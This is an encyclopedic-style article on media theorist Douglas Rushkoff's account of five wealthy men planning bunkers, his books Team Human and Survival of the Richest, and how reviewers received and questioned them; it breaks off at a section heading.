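# Douglas Rushkoff's critique of tech-elite escapism: reception, influence and criticism

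## The 2018 essay and the reviews of Team Human, 2018 to 2021

Douglas Rushkoff is an American media theorist who argues that the richest people in technology and finance would rather escape the damage their businesses do than prevent it. The argument became widely known through an anecdote in *Survival of the Richest*, an essay on the online publishing platform Medium, about a meeting at which five wealthy men asked him how to live through a collapse of society and keep their armed guards obedient (Rushkoff, 2018). In a 2022 book with the same main title, he developed that story into a theory of tech wealth, which he calls the Mindset and has since applied to artificial intelligence (AI). His critics object mainly that he relies on anecdote and generalizes too broadly, and that he treats fear of AI as a fantasy of the elite.

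Rushkoff teaches media theory and digital economics at Queens College, part of the City University of New York. He began as an internet enthusiast. In 1992 he signed a contract for *Cyberia*, a book about the internet subcultures of the American West Coast. Bell and Chaplin (2025), in *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros*, report his recollection that the publisher cancelled it the next year because it expected the internet to be over before the book came out. Another publisher issued it in 1994. In *We Still Haven’t Reached the Best Part of the Trip*, Rushkoff recalls believing that the internet would do for humanity what LSD did for the individual, until *Wired* magazine and Wall Street speculators recast it as a business opportunity. He told CalArts in an interview that the turn came the day Netscape, which made an early web browser, became a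 public company. Queens College's faculty page, *Douglas Rushkoff*, credits him with twenty books and several documentaries for the PBS series *Frontline*. He had published one of the books, *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus: How Growth Became the Enemy of Prosperity*, before the essay. He was therefore already a critic of the industry, and the meeting illustrated his view more than it shaped it.

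Preppers are people who store supplies or build shelters against a collapse of society. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, for instance by copying a mind into a computer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes that most of the major figures in the field signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing that danger to be a global priority. The 2018 essay is about prepping and transhumanism. It mentions AI as something rich men might merge with or use to replace their guards, but does not list it among the disasters they feared.

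### The bunker story

The essay appeared on 5 July 2018 and describes a meeting from the previous year. By Rushkoff's account, he was invited to a luxury private resort to give a keynote speech on "the future of technology". The fee was about half his annual salary as a professor and the largest he had ever been offered for a talk. He expected a hundred or so investment bankers. Instead, he sat at a plain round table and his hosts brought in his audience, five men "from the upper echelon of the hedge fund world". He does not name them or the resort.

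They first asked investors' questions, such as whether to choose bitcoin or Ethereum and whether quantum computing was real. Then they asked whether the climate crisis would hurt New Zealand or Alaska less. They asked whether Google was really building a home for the brain of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and whether his consciousness would survive the move or die and be reborn as a new one. Finally, the chief executive of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker system, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?"

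The men used "the Event" to mean whatever ends normal life, whether environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, an unstoppable virus or a computer attack that brings everything down. They spent the rest of the hour discussing their guards. They knew they would need armed protection from angry mobs, but not how they would pay for it once money was worthless, or what would stop the guards from choosing their own leader. They considered putting combination locks on the food supply and keeping the combinations to themselves, making the guards wear disciplinary collars in return for survival, or building robots to do the job if the technology came in time. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards very well now, like family, and to extend the same decency to their supply chains and to how they shared wealth, which would make an Event less likely. The advice amused the men, who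 thought it was too late to prevent one.

Rushkoff then generalizes from the five men to the technology industry. He writes that they were "taking their cue" from Elon Musk colonizing Mars, Peter Thiel reversing ageing, and Sam Altman and Kurzweil uploading their minds into supercomputers. (Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX, Thiel is a technology investor, and Altman leads the AI company OpenAI.) For such people, he concludes, the future of technology "is really about just one thing: escape." He does not say that any of these four attended, and Kurzweil is the only one he reports the five mentioning, in their questions. His other evidence is links to news stories about Musk's Mars colony, Thiel's interest in young people's blood, and a Silicon Valley billionaire who paid a company to preserve his brain. Even if the stories are accurate, they concern the private projects of famous men. They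 do not show what five hedge-fund managers had in mind, let alone that technology as a whole is for escape.

The essay also makes a point that doesn't depend on the meeting. Rushkoff argues that digital businesses hide the harm they do to miners, workers in forced labor, and families who pick through toxic electronic waste. His example is Fairphone, a company that set out to make an ethical phone, found it impossible and now calls its products "fairer". In his account, ignoring the harm makes it worse, which makes the rich want to withdraw further and pay for more technology to do so. This causal claim could be tested against supply chains and spending. The essay gives it a few paragraphs, and most readers seem to have remembered the collars instead.

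### First circulation

Newser's *The Super-Wealthy Are Prepping for a Cataclysmic Future* (2018) summarized the essay a day after publication. CNBC republished it on 11 July, and three days later Steve from Colorado (2018) pasted CNBC's copy into an online discussion group as *Survival of the richest*. The Guardian ran the essay on 24 July as *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2018), with two changes that affected its meaning. A new line under the headline attributed the plans to "Silicon Valley's elite", although the men in the story came from hedge funds. The Guardian also ended the text several paragraphs early, at the phrase "a lifeboat for the elite", which left out Rushkoff's advice to the men and his closing thought that being human is "a team sport".

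Most of those who passed the story on believed it. *The Ultimate Question About The Future*, a column in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, opens with one acquaintance after another asking "Have you read it?" and then argues with the billionaires about why anyone would want to live that way. Patheos' *The Escape of the Rich and The Masque of the Red Death* called it a "very good and very scary essay going around", but misidentified the five as investment bankers, the audience Rushkoff had expected and did not get. Leggett, in *Survival of the Richest*, a guest post on the site MyGridGB, wrote that "one knows this kind of conversation must be going on" and that it was interesting to have an insider's view. That remark explains much of the story's success, because people readily share stories that confirm what they already believe, but such a belief is a poor reason to accept the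 story. Neither Leggett's prior conviction nor MediaPost's dismay corroborates Rushkoff's account.

Some readers did disagree on the technology forum Slashdot, where *Are the Wealthy Plotting To Leave Us Behind?* drew 412 comments. One highly rated reply called the whole idea "colossally stupid". It argued that once the electronics fail, the rich will lose the records of their wealth and have nothing to pay their guards with, while farmers and mechanics will still have skills that people need. The men Rushkoff met had already noticed the problem of paying the guards. Another commenter compared the rich to anyone who saves for retirement or buys insurance. This is a better objection to the essay because it accepts that the rich are building bunkers but denies that the bunkers reveal anything special about them.

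It is hard to say how many people read the essay. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (2022) and The Conversation both call it viral, but neither gives a figure. Rushkoff (2022), in *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, says the "much-circulated" piece led to "an option for a movie", meaning that someone bought the right to develop it as a film, but he does not name the buyer.

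The most telling responses came from businesses that serve rich preppers. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, an extract from the later book, Rushkoff (2022) recalls that they wrote to him almost at once, hoping for an introduction to the five men. They included an estate agent for disaster-proof property, a company taking reservations for its third underground housing project, and a security firm. He also says he posted the essay before his flight home had landed, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening words, "Last year". If the letters came as he describes, they are better evidence than the bloggers' reactions, because they suggest that a trade already expects such customers. They do not confirm that the meeting took place, since the sellers had learned of it from the essay.

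J. C. Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia who had watched the Soviet Union fall, wrote to Rushkoff and became a character in the book. He told Rushkoff that he had "stirred up a bees' nest" and agreed that the wealthy would have trouble with their security teams. Cole was setting up "safe haven" farms within three hours' drive of New York, one outside Princeton and one at a secret location in the Poconos. For $3 million, an investor would get a fortified refuge and a stake in a network of local farms meant to make food shortages less likely. Rushkoff visited and learned to fire a Glock. Cole told him that he worried less about gangs with guns than about a woman at the gate with a baby, asking for food. Cole's plan is close to Rushkoff's own advice to the five men, except that it includes guns. By 2022 Cole had found no investors, which Rushkoff takes as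 a sign that rich preppers do not want the cooperative kind of shelter. One unsold project is weak evidence for that, since investors may have doubted the farms themselves.

### Team Human

The closing line about a team sport pointed to Rushkoff's next book, *Team Human*, which W. W. Norton published in January 2019. The title came from an exchange he described to Worth. When he defended the parts of life that computers do not record, "a singularity person like Kurzweil" told him he said so only because he was human, and Rushkoff replied that, fine, he was on team human. In the same conversation with Worth, he described the billionaires' Alaska and New Zealand as the only other place to go.

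The book consists of 100 short numbered statements, some a few pages long and some a single sentence. Its central claim is that people are biologically social and become fully human only together, but the technologies and markets that once connected them now keep them apart. Michigan Public's *'Team Human' Stresses That The Future Lies In Connection And Cooperation* (2019) summarizes the book's historical argument that rulers have always stayed one medium ahead of the ruled. Rulers had writing when the people could only listen, and they controlled the presses when the people could only read. When the web let everyone publish, a few companies took over the platforms. Rushkoff also told Knowledge at Wharton that constant interruption, which only emergency operators and air traffic controllers once had to endure, now keeps people from forming solidarity.

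The book's discussion of AI concerns values and work. *Team Human vs. Team AI* (2019), which Rushkoff adapted from the book for strategy+business, begins by explaining machine learning. People give a program a goal and a great deal of data, and it keeps whatever works, "regardless of its other consequences". His example is a social media algorithm that shows users pictures of their former partners having fun, because jealous people click and the company told the program to maximize clicks. The system will therefore pursue whatever value its builders put in, whether efficiency or growth, by means that nobody chose.

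Researchers who worry about AI risk often start from the same mechanism and ask what happens when the system becomes very powerful. Rushkoff instead turns to work and human values. He says that workers are unknowingly training their replacements, since a ride-hailing app records how drivers handle the road, and that automation looks cheap only because its makers leave out the mines, the energy and the waste. He doubts that machines will replace everyone as soon as experts predict. He regards joblessness as manageable if societies share out the surplus in some way other than through jobs. He sees the "real threat" as people absorbing the values they have built into the machines and coming to judge themselves by speed and efficiency.

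### The reviews

Admirers of *Team Human* liked its energy and clarity. In an NPR review carried by Michigan Public, the astrophysicist Adam Frank called the book "remarkably brief and accessible" and found its history of power and media fascinating. The Earthbound Report (2019) called it "witty, accessible, and highly quotable". The warmest review appeared in Fair Observer, where the reviewer ranked Rushkoff near the physicist Freeman Dyson for brilliance and said that mathematics proves him right about human sociability. The reviewer admitted to bias. He had been a guest on Rushkoff's podcast, and the proof he was referring to is a paper he wrote with his wife, which *Team Human* cites.

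Literary Hub's *Team Human*, a digest of four reviews, rates the reception as mixed. The most careful criticism in it is by Steven Poole of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose review Book Marks excerpts at greater length. Poole wrote that the book "rarely pauses to consider pesky counterexamples", that it passes over many complications in imagining a golden age before the internet, and that it gives "a thoroughly garbled account" of how vinyl differs from digital music, apparently from technical misunderstanding. He also credited Rushkoff with "infectious élan and energy", a phrase the bookseller Fishpond prints as the *Journal*'s praise. In the next sentence of the review, Poole suggests that the book's own fractured attention may be a symptom of the problem it describes.

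Publishers Weekly's 2018 review of *Team Human* called the book a "scattershot jeremiad" and gave two examples. In one, Rushkoff connects the ones and zeros of computer code with politicians who quit trade blocs and demand walls. In the other, he says that capitalism will need a civilization-changing innovation every month or even every week to sustain the growth it requires. The magazine does not argue against either claim, but it hardly has to. The first treats a metaphor as a cause, and the second is a quantitative claim that needs a calculation to support it.

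These complaints, like Poole's about counterexamples and digital audio, are about evidence. They would hold even for a reader who shared all of Rushkoff's politics. The dispute over his history is also about evidence, but nobody settled it. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Road to Nowhere* finds it bizarre to argue that kings monopolized writing to control their subjects, while Frank admired that argument. Neither reviewer cites a historian.

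Much of the other hostility is political. Publishers Weekly objects to "anticapitalist posturing" and "leftish" concerns, and the Free Beacon, a conservative site, says Rushkoff applies the motto "Capitalism bad / Socialism good" to everything technological. The Free Beacon also criticizes the style, mocking the title as a cheerleaders' chant and complaining that a hundred sections make the book choppy. The same reviewer agrees with Rushkoff about several harms of digital technology, and adds that the public's worries about AI are mostly silly science fiction, while real AI is already counting clicks on Facebook.

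Critics of different tempers agreed that the book offers little practical guidance. Poole found its concrete suggestions "rather thin". The Free Beacon asked how exactly people were supposed to "intervene in the machine", and Publishers Weekly told readers to look for a better game plan. Engadget (2019), in a friendly report of Rushkoff's talk at the South by Southwest festival, observed that he prescribes no specific fixes and calls the book a manifesto. This criticism is a little harsh, since The Earthbound Report picked out open-source software, commons and cooperatively owned platforms among the book's ideas. A lack of remedies would make the book less useful, but its account of the problem could still be right. However, Rushkoff offers the book as a way to "remake society", and his advice to "find the others" leaves most of that work to the reader.

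Frank, Publishers Weekly, the Free Beacon, The Earthbound Report and Fair Observer all reviewed *Team Human* without mentioning the bunker story, which became the basis of Rushkoff's next book. They questioned or praised his account of history and his grasp of technology.

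## Reviews of Survival of the Richest, 2022 to 2024

W. W. Norton published *Survival of the Richest: Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* in September 2022. Rushkoff opens the book with the bunker story and spends most of the rest on the Mindset, his name for the belief he thinks lay behind the men's questions. Most reviewers shared his dislike of tech billionaires but disagreed about whether the Mindset explains them.

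### The Mindset

At its simplest, the Mindset is the belief that enough money and technology let the winners escape the harm they cause. Rushkoff compares it to building a car fast enough to outrun its own exhaust. In his "insulation equation", he asks whether people can earn enough to shield themselves from the damage they do by earning it.

Rushkoff gave an example in the interview *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (Hendrix, 2022). He said that Epson made a printer that counts its pages and stops working after a set number, so that the owner has to buy another. He supposes that whoever approved the design understands climate change and expects the profit to help them escape its effects.

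Despite its name, the equation contains no quantities. A quantified version would compare the protection that an extra dollar buys with the harm that earning it does to the earner. For one rich person, the protection could easily exceed the harm, because he keeps all the protection while the pollution spreads over everybody. Rushkoff therefore needs a second claim, that no private shelter would survive a real collapse, and he supports it by arguing that shelters depend on outside supplies. Mold in a sealed underground garden would be fatal because nobody could bring in fresh soil. An island needs deliveries by air and sea, and someone has to replace its solar panels and water filters.

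The "dumbwaiter effect" is Rushkoff's name for using technology to put suffering out of sight. Pollen (2024), in *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, explains that the term refers to Thomas Jefferson's dumbwaiter, a small lift that carried food from the kitchen to the dining room. In Rushkoff's reading, its purpose was to keep Jefferson's guests from seeing the enslaved people who served them, although it appeared to save labor. Online shopping can work the same way, because a customer can order and receive a parcel without ever seeing the warehouse.

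Rushkoff borrowed some of this critique. Both The Conversation and Craib (2023), in *Escape Therapy*, trace the Mindset to "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. Barbrook and Cameron argued that a shared faith in technology had allowed Silicon Valley to combine the hippies' love of personal freedom with free-market economics. They also used Jefferson's dumbwaiter to make much the same point about hidden labor as Rushkoff does. His main addition is the tech elite's wish to escape.

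Rushkoff also gives a much longer definition of the Mindset in a 2022 article announcing the book. He says its foundations include an atheistic "scientism" (roughly, the view that only what science can measure is real), faith in technology to solve problems, a habit of seeing human relationships as markets, a fear of nature and women, and a need to think one's own ideas unprecedented. They also include adherence to the "biases of digital code", which means sorting everything into ones and zeros, or winners and losers. That habit, he argues, is why believers need a final catastrophe to settle who has won. He told Hendrix that he had first planned to blame capitalism, but then decided that digital technology and finance share a deeper habit of "going meta", or climbing a level above whatever is in the way. Traders move from goods to shares and from shares to derivatives, and Mark Zuckerberg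 turned to the metaverse when Facebook's growth was stalling.

### The favorable reviews

Pollen's essay in *The Nation* makes the fullest case for the book. He thinks Rushkoff is right to connect Elon Musk's Mars colony, Jeff Bezos's plan to move heavy industry into orbit and Ray Kurzweil's hope of uploading his mind, because in each case a rich man would rather leave a problem behind than help reduce it. Pollen also accepts Rushkoff's argument that admiring such schemes harms everyone else by drawing money and attention away from public ones.

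Rushkoff's best example is ReGen Villages, a project by James Ehrlich, a former game designer, for new settlements that would produce their own food, water and energy. Rushkoff objects that Ehrlich wants to buy empty land and start again when he could help an existing village. The book needs more evidence like this, which concerns a named project and a choice that anyone can check. But ReGen is a plan for living in neighborhoods, which is not obviously the same thing as a bunker.

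Kirkus Reviews called the book "thorough and authoritative". It credited Rushkoff with showing how market goals had corrupted a hopeful technology and found his closing advice reasonable, but thought his disdain for his subjects was sometimes too evident. Publishers Weekly called the book a "fascinating and distressing account" of how the very rich prepare for doomsday, but found a couple of chapters somewhat tangential. Barnes & Noble quotes a line from each of two other reviews, though booksellers choose such lines to promote the book. In *The Washington Post*, Nick Romeo wrote that Rushkoff provides "a powerful critique" of the attitudes and technologies behind the billionaires' deceptions. Carolyn Wong Simpkins's praise in *Science* was more modest, saying that the book reveals "fascinating tidbits" about survival strategies.

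Some of the praise came from people close to Rushkoff. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called the book "great" in a thread from his site Pluralistic (2022) and disclosed that Rushkoff is an old friend. The *New York Journal of Books* pointed out that the cover carries praise from the writer Naomi Klein, whom Rushkoff quotes favorably in the book. These ties don't make the praise insincere, but Pollen's review is more useful because he reconstructs the argument, and a reader can disagree with it.

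### Who did he talk to?

The same *New York Journal of Books* reviewer agreed with Rushkoff's premise but was annoyed by the book. The meeting in the desert is over by page nine, and the reviewer found that the rest was mostly facts anyone could find on Google, along with scenes from the elite conferences Rushkoff says he deplores. The Conversation's reviewer objected that Rushkoff has not interviewed any of the tech billionaires he writes about, so he doesn't really know what motivates them. They appear in the book as symbols of greed. New Humanist called the book entertaining and necessary but found "too much scorn and not enough substance". Craib was puzzled that so many invitations to lofts and desert retreats had produced so little insight.

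Rushkoff answered the complaint in Popular Science. He said readers expected the billionaires' escape plans, but the book is about their escape *fantasies*, which all involve separating oneself from everybody else. He was more exasperated in Current Affairs' *The Apocalyptic Delusions of the Silicon Valley Elite* (2023). Interviewers kept asking him how a bunker gets its air. "Dude, I am not a bunker expert!" he said, adding that he is a sociologist who studies why people think this way.

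That reply answers the readers who wanted details of the bunkers. Spencer Greenhalgh, who reviewed the book on his own site in 2024, had expected a whole volume on bunkers and was glad to find a study of the attitude behind them. But the reply doesn't answer The Conversation's objection. If anything, it raises the standard of evidence, because learning what a bunker's owner daydreams about requires asking him or reading what he has written, whereas an engineer can inspect the bunker without meeting him. The Conversation's reviewer suggests an obvious text that Rushkoff does not mention, *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg imagine a "cognitive elite" free of governments. Peter Thiel wrote the foreword to the 2020 reprint.

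Rushkoff's own account of the meeting also fits the distinction poorly. He argues in the extract that the men must have wanted to discuss philosophy, since they would have hired a security expert for practical advice. Yet he reports that they asked whether a shelter needs its own air supply and how likely groundwater contamination was. One of them had a plan, though a bad one. Rushkoff told Popular Science that when he asked this man how he would keep his underground pool chlorinated, the man took out a notebook and said, "Hmm… supplies".

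### How far the term stretches

The Conversation's reviewer called the Mindset "frustratingly vague". The term sometimes means roughly libertarianism, but elsewhere it covers growth-based capitalism, colonialism and narcissism, and Rushkoff connects it to the plots of Aristotelian drama and to noun-heavy Western languages. PopMatters' *The Elites Who Are Just So Over Humanity* praised the book but also called the term too broad in places. Craib compared the effect to a transcribed TED talk.

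Some of the links Rushkoff draws are better than they sound, including the one about drama, which comes from his training as a theater director. He told Hendrix that his teachers built every story toward a climax, and that investors likewise build every company toward an "exit", the sale or stock-market listing that pays them. He suggests that people used to working toward exits come to expect one for civilization. The analogy is neat and may be true, but he gives no example of an investor who reasons this way.

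The passage on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, illustrates the problem, and The Conversation's reviewer traces its steps. Rushkoff describes an argument about morality with the biologist Richard Dawkins at a Manhattan dinner party in the 1990s. He then says that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett regard the brain as mere hardware. He next turns to a photograph of all three on Epstein's jet, on their way to a TED conference, and finally calls Epstein "truly the model, self-sovereign, transhumanist billionaire prepper".

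The reviewer objects that using the photograph is guilt by association, and that Epstein was not a prepper, since there is no record of him expecting society to collapse. None of the four men was a Silicon Valley titan, either. Both points are right. A shared flight is not evidence of anyone's theory of mind, nor is holding such a theory evidence of complicity in a crime.

Rushkoff (2026) returned to the subject in *My Dinner with Jeffrey*, after his daughter found his name in the Epstein files. His former literary agent had copied him on group emails that also went to Epstein. Rushkoff says he never met Epstein, but he once attended a dinner and learned some twenty years later that Epstein had paid for it. He grants that anyone can end up in the wrong place, but insists that Epstein did not choose his scientists at random. He argues that if people are only machines carrying out genetic instructions,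 it becomes easier to use them.

This is a better argument than the photograph because it gives a reason the ideas might matter, but it still lacks evidence that Epstein reasoned that way. Rushkoff's own story also counts against it. By his account, Epstein's money paid for the online magazine in which he and the musician Brian Eno published alongside the scientists, yet Rushkoff rejects the view of human beings that he thinks attracted Epstein. Doctorow's example counts against it too. He accepts the link between "nihilistic scientism" and Epstein, but he is a staunch materialist whose politics are close to Rushkoff's, and he said those chapters made uncomfortable reading. Evidently a person can believe that minds are physical and still care what happens to other people, so the harm must come from something else.

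Ahmed (2025), in *How Epstein Channelled Race Science and 'Climate Culling' Into Silicon Valley’s AI*, reports that the files show talk of racial hierarchy, genetic "optimisation" and climate-driven population culling in Big Tech circles. That would bring Epstein somewhat closer to the tech elite Rushkoff describes, and make him less marginal to the industry than The Conversation's reviewer supposed, though it would not make him a prepper.

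Greenhalgh had a smaller complaint of the same kind about the book's appeals to neuroscience. In one, quoted in New Humanist, Rushkoff likens wealth and power to losing the part of the brain that is "critical to empathy". The comparison is odd because he attacks others for treating people as hardware.

### Losers, nostalgia and lawnmowers

Craib, who has written a history of libertarian attempts to found private territories, criticized the book from the left. He objected most to Rushkoff's remark that the five men are "actually the losers", victims of the economic game's narrow rules. Craib tried and failed to imagine how this could be true of men who influence elections, cities and the economy. He writes that they may live vapid lives but are hardly victims.

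Rushkoff's defense is that he meant to make the tech elite seem smaller. He told WBUR's *In 'Survival of the Richest,' author Douglas Rushkoff examines the escape plans* (2022) that he deliberately wrote a black comedy because people who can laugh at the Mindset become more immune to it. Pollen agrees that laughter is the right response. Craib doubts this, noting that when a Netflix cartoon mocked bunkers and floating cities, the Seasteading Institute, which promotes such cities, used the mockery in its publicity. One institute's marketing does not settle whether ridicule works, but Rushkoff offers no evidence that it does.

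Craib also wonders whether billionaires keep inviting Rushkoff because they can tolerate his critique. Some evidently can't, since Rushkoff wrote in May 2022 that merely announcing the book had led sponsors to cancel two of his talks.

Craib calls Rushkoff naïve and nostalgic about the early internet, which Rushkoff describes as a playground for the counterculture that the market later took over. Citing the historian Fred Turner, Craib replies that the counterculture was already entrepreneurial and hierarchical, with its own problems of race and gender. Rushkoff partly concedes this. PopMatters quotes his admission that he and his fellow ravers did not see that keeping government off the internet would open it to corporations. *The Defector* (Harris, 2023), a profile in *Wired*, is about this change of heart, and the magazine presented him as a founding optimist now "renouncing the digital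 revolution". That overstates the break, since Rushkoff had criticized the industry for years and told Hendrix that the devices themselves are wonderful. A more serious problem is that his account of the early internet conflicts with his own history of the Mindset. He traces the Mindset to the beginnings of empirical science, and his page for the book goes back to the enclosure of common land in the Middle Ages. If its roots are that old, the internet of 1992 can hardly have been free of them.

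Reviewers disagree about Rushkoff's remedies. He ends the book by recommending a "softer, more open, and more responsible comportment" toward one another. Craib, who wanted regulation, prosecutions and expropriation, imagines the bunker owners agreeing with this. The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer notes that the way forward appears on page 185 and takes one paragraph. Rushkoff gave Hendrix the example of ten or twenty households sharing one good lawnmower, so that they buy less and need less money. New Humanist defends him because he never claimed to be radical, and PopMatters says the small scale of his proposals is part of the point.

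Craib is a little unfair here. He says the book contains no structural changes, but his own summary of it includes new tax policy and unions for gig workers. Still, his complaint has some basis in the theory. Sharing a lawnmower is a sensible way to begin breaking the Mindset if it is a habit everyone has, but it won't affect the power of a few hundred people if that is the problem.

### Electric cars and solar panels

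Rushkoff dismisses electric cars and solar panels as further products of the Mindset. He argues that making them uses up resources and that the cars draw on a grid that still burns coal. He would rather people shared cars, walked, worked from home or worked less. The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer replies that the actual alternative, for now, is gasoline and diesel vehicles, and that urging Americans to carpool has never worked. A reader at werd.io thinks the diagnosis is "right on" but also objects to the skepticism about renewable energy.

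The critics have the stronger argument here. To show that an electric car is a false solution, Rushkoff would have to compare its lifetime damage with that of the gasoline car it replaces, but he points only to the mining behind the electric car. His reply is that both cars are the wrong choice. He told Hendrix that a massive cut in energy use would be an easier answer to climate change, with each person perhaps visiting Europe once in a lifetime. But as PopMatters complains, he hurries past the difficulties of such a transition, so it is hard to see how it would be easier.

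Publishers Weekly found a more defensible argument in the book, that climate projects designed for economic growth mainly make the rich richer. This argument is about who profits, so it could be true even of a solar farm that cuts emissions.

### What would count against it?

Rushkoff has made the Mindset hard to disprove. He told Current Affairs that "we all have it to some extent" and gave the example of his father, who worked his way out of a tenement to raise his children somewhere better. He told WBUR that there are two kinds of tech response to the apocalypse. One man flees to an island with his Navy SEALs, and another goes to the World Economic Forum at Davos with software to save the planet. If leaving and staying to help are both symptoms, it is hard to think of behavior that isn't one. Even doubting that money will protect its owner seems to count, though the Mindset is supposed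 to be a belief that it will. The five men were worried because they thought their money would become worthless, and Rushkoff told WBUR that such people realize the equation no longer works.

Rushkoff's reply in Popular Science makes this problem worse. People with an escape plan can be identified because a plan has a site and a budget, but almost anyone can have a fantasy of getting away from other people.

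Researchers could test a narrower version of the theory, that rich people who believe they can buy their way out of a disaster do less to prevent it. They could compare technology founders who own shelters with equally rich founders who don't, looking at how much their companies pollute and which laws they lobby against. If the shelter owners did no worse, that would count against the theory. So would evidence that people without the other traits on Rushkoff's list buy bunkers just as readily, and he supplies some. Rising S, a Texas company, sells shelters for $40,000 to $8.3 million. Its logo has three crucifixes, and Rushkoff himself thinks it caters more to evangelical Christians than to tech billionaires.

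## How the bunker story spread and changed, 2018 to 2026

The story of the five men and their guards has spread more widely than the theory Rushkoff built on it, and he has complained about this more than once. In *The Intentional Collapse*, Rushkoff (2025) wrote that interviewers still ask him only about the opening chapter of *Survival of the Richest*, although the book is about "an entire world view". The story has also changed, slightly in his own retellings and much more in other people's.

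### Rushkoff's own versions

The two main written versions are the 2018 essay and the book extract in *The Observer*, the Sunday sister paper of *The Guardian*. Rushkoff's online archive dates the extract 9 April 2022, almost certainly a misreading of 4/9, the British way of writing 4 September. That year 9 April fell on a Saturday and 4 September on a Sunday, and MetaFilter readers began discussing the extract on 4 September, in *The super-rich preppers planning to save themselves from the apocalypse* (2022). The book came out two days later, and Rushkoff told the story again in two interviews.

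| Version | Fee, as a share of his salary | The men | Their guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushkoff, essay, July 2018 | About half | Five men from "the hedge fund world" | Guards they expect to need |
| Rushkoff, extract, 4 September 2022 | Not given | Five men from "the tech investing and hedge-fund world", at least two of them billionaires | One man has a dozen Navy SEALs on call |
| WBUR, 6 September 2022 | One third | Five investors, at least two of them billionaires and the rest close to it | The men have contracted Navy SEALs |
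| Hendrix, 6 September 2022 | "Between a third and half" | Five men, two of them definitely billionaires | A security force |
| Rushkoff, October 2025 | Not given | "Five ultra-wealthy dudes" | Navy SEALs |

The change in the fee is the least important. Rushkoff was evidently remembering a rough proportion, and Blätter's *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025), a German text drawn from the book, puts it at about a third. The smaller figure makes the story slightly less striking, so the change hardly looks like embellishment.

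In the 2018 essay, the men worry about guards they will one day have to hire. In the extract, one of them has already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to make their way to his compound at a signal, and on WBUR the arrangement seems to belong to the whole group. Rushkoff may have had good reasons for omitting the SEALs at first, such as protecting a source, but it is odd to leave such a striking detail out of an essay about this problem.

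Other changes bring the meeting closer to the theory. The men now have an interest in tech investing, which suits a book about tech billionaires. The extract leaves out their question about Ray Kurzweil's brain, their only recorded interest in uploading minds, and adds practical ones about biological warfare and how long to plan on surviving without help. In the extract, they also use words such as "sovereignty" and "autonomy", which Rushkoff takes as a sign that they wanted to discuss philosophy. He did not report that vocabulary in 2018. Details that first appear after the theory are weaker support for it than notes made at the time would be, although a writer who has thought about an encounter for four years will notice things he first passed over, and a book has room for details such as the three-hour limousine ride and the golf cart.

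Rushkoff also claims that he posted his article before his flight home had landed. VICE's *Billionaires Are Building Luxury Bunkers to Escape Doomsday*, which recounts his appearance in a VICE TV series, places the meeting "just after Trump's inauguration", so early in 2017. The Medium essay came out nearly a year and a half later, in July 2018. An earlier post would explain the gap, but he does not identify one, and when he announced the book in May 2022 he mentioned only the Medium article. He probably shortened the interval to make a better scene. The discrepancy doesn't suggest that he invented the meeting, but it does make the small details of his account less reliable.

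### What others changed

The book's publicity was already less careful than the book. Its official description, reprinted in You Are Not So Smart's *The psychology behind the apocalyptic anxieties creating a surge of billionaire preppers* (2022), opens with "Five mysterious billionaires", though Rushkoff vouches for only two being billionaires. He isn't always careful himself. In one summary of the book, he says he "gave a talk for a small group of tech billionaires", when the point of the story is that there was no talk.

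Reviewers and reporters went further in describing the men's wealth. Kirkus Reviews called them "five of the world's richest men". Futurism called them "five of the world's wealthiest men", described a "secret meeting" and said the story was "100 percent real life". The South China Morning Post also called them five of the richest men in the world, but added in brackets that Rushkoff did not say who they were and that at least two were billionaires. The description is doubtful if Rushkoff could be sure that only two of the five were billionaires.

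Retellings also changed the location of the meeting. Library Journal set it on "a remote island", perhaps because the book also discusses island retreats. In May 2023, CleanTechnica's *Douglas Rushkoff Says Tech Gurus Don't Want You To Know What They Know* moved it from a desert resort to a private island in the Pacific and described the men as "five of the wealthiest tech billionaires on Earth". The article also treats "The Event" as Rushkoff's own name for total climate collapse, but the term was the men's and covered much more than climate.

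Nearly all these errors make the men richer, closer to Silicon Valley or harder to reach, and none seems to do the opposite. The number of retellings doesn't make the story more credible, because they all come from Rushkoff, directly or indirectly.

*Bunker Mentality*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in May 2025, handles the story better than most. It attributes the SEALs to only one of the five men and says that Rushkoff has not named them. It then turns to other billionaires whose preparations are on public record, "separate to his experience". Few other retellings distinguished Rushkoff's account from the public evidence.

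### Has anyone confirmed the meeting?

No journalist appears to have verified Rushkoff's story. The coverage contains no names for the five men, no second witness, and no comment from the resort or whoever booked him. None of the men seems to have come forward to confirm the story or complain about it.

Rushkoff probably knows who the men are. He told WBUR that he couldn't find the exact wealth of three of them, which suggests he had names to look up. He could give those names in confidence to a reporter, who could then check the booking or the payment without identifying the men in print. The story is therefore easier to test than it seems, but unfortunately none of the outlets that ran it reports having tried.

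Rushkoff's account of the meeting is plausible but unverified. Its core has stayed the same since 2018. Five men at a table ask him whether to choose bitcoin or Ethereum, and New Zealand or Alaska, then spend an hour on guards. The story doesn't flatter him much, since he took a large fee he had doubts about and his audience ignored his advice, and paid speakers do get strange invitations. But the account rests on one witness, and his consistency doesn't prove that it is true. "100 percent real life" overstates what anyone but Rushkoff and his hosts can know.

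### What five men could show

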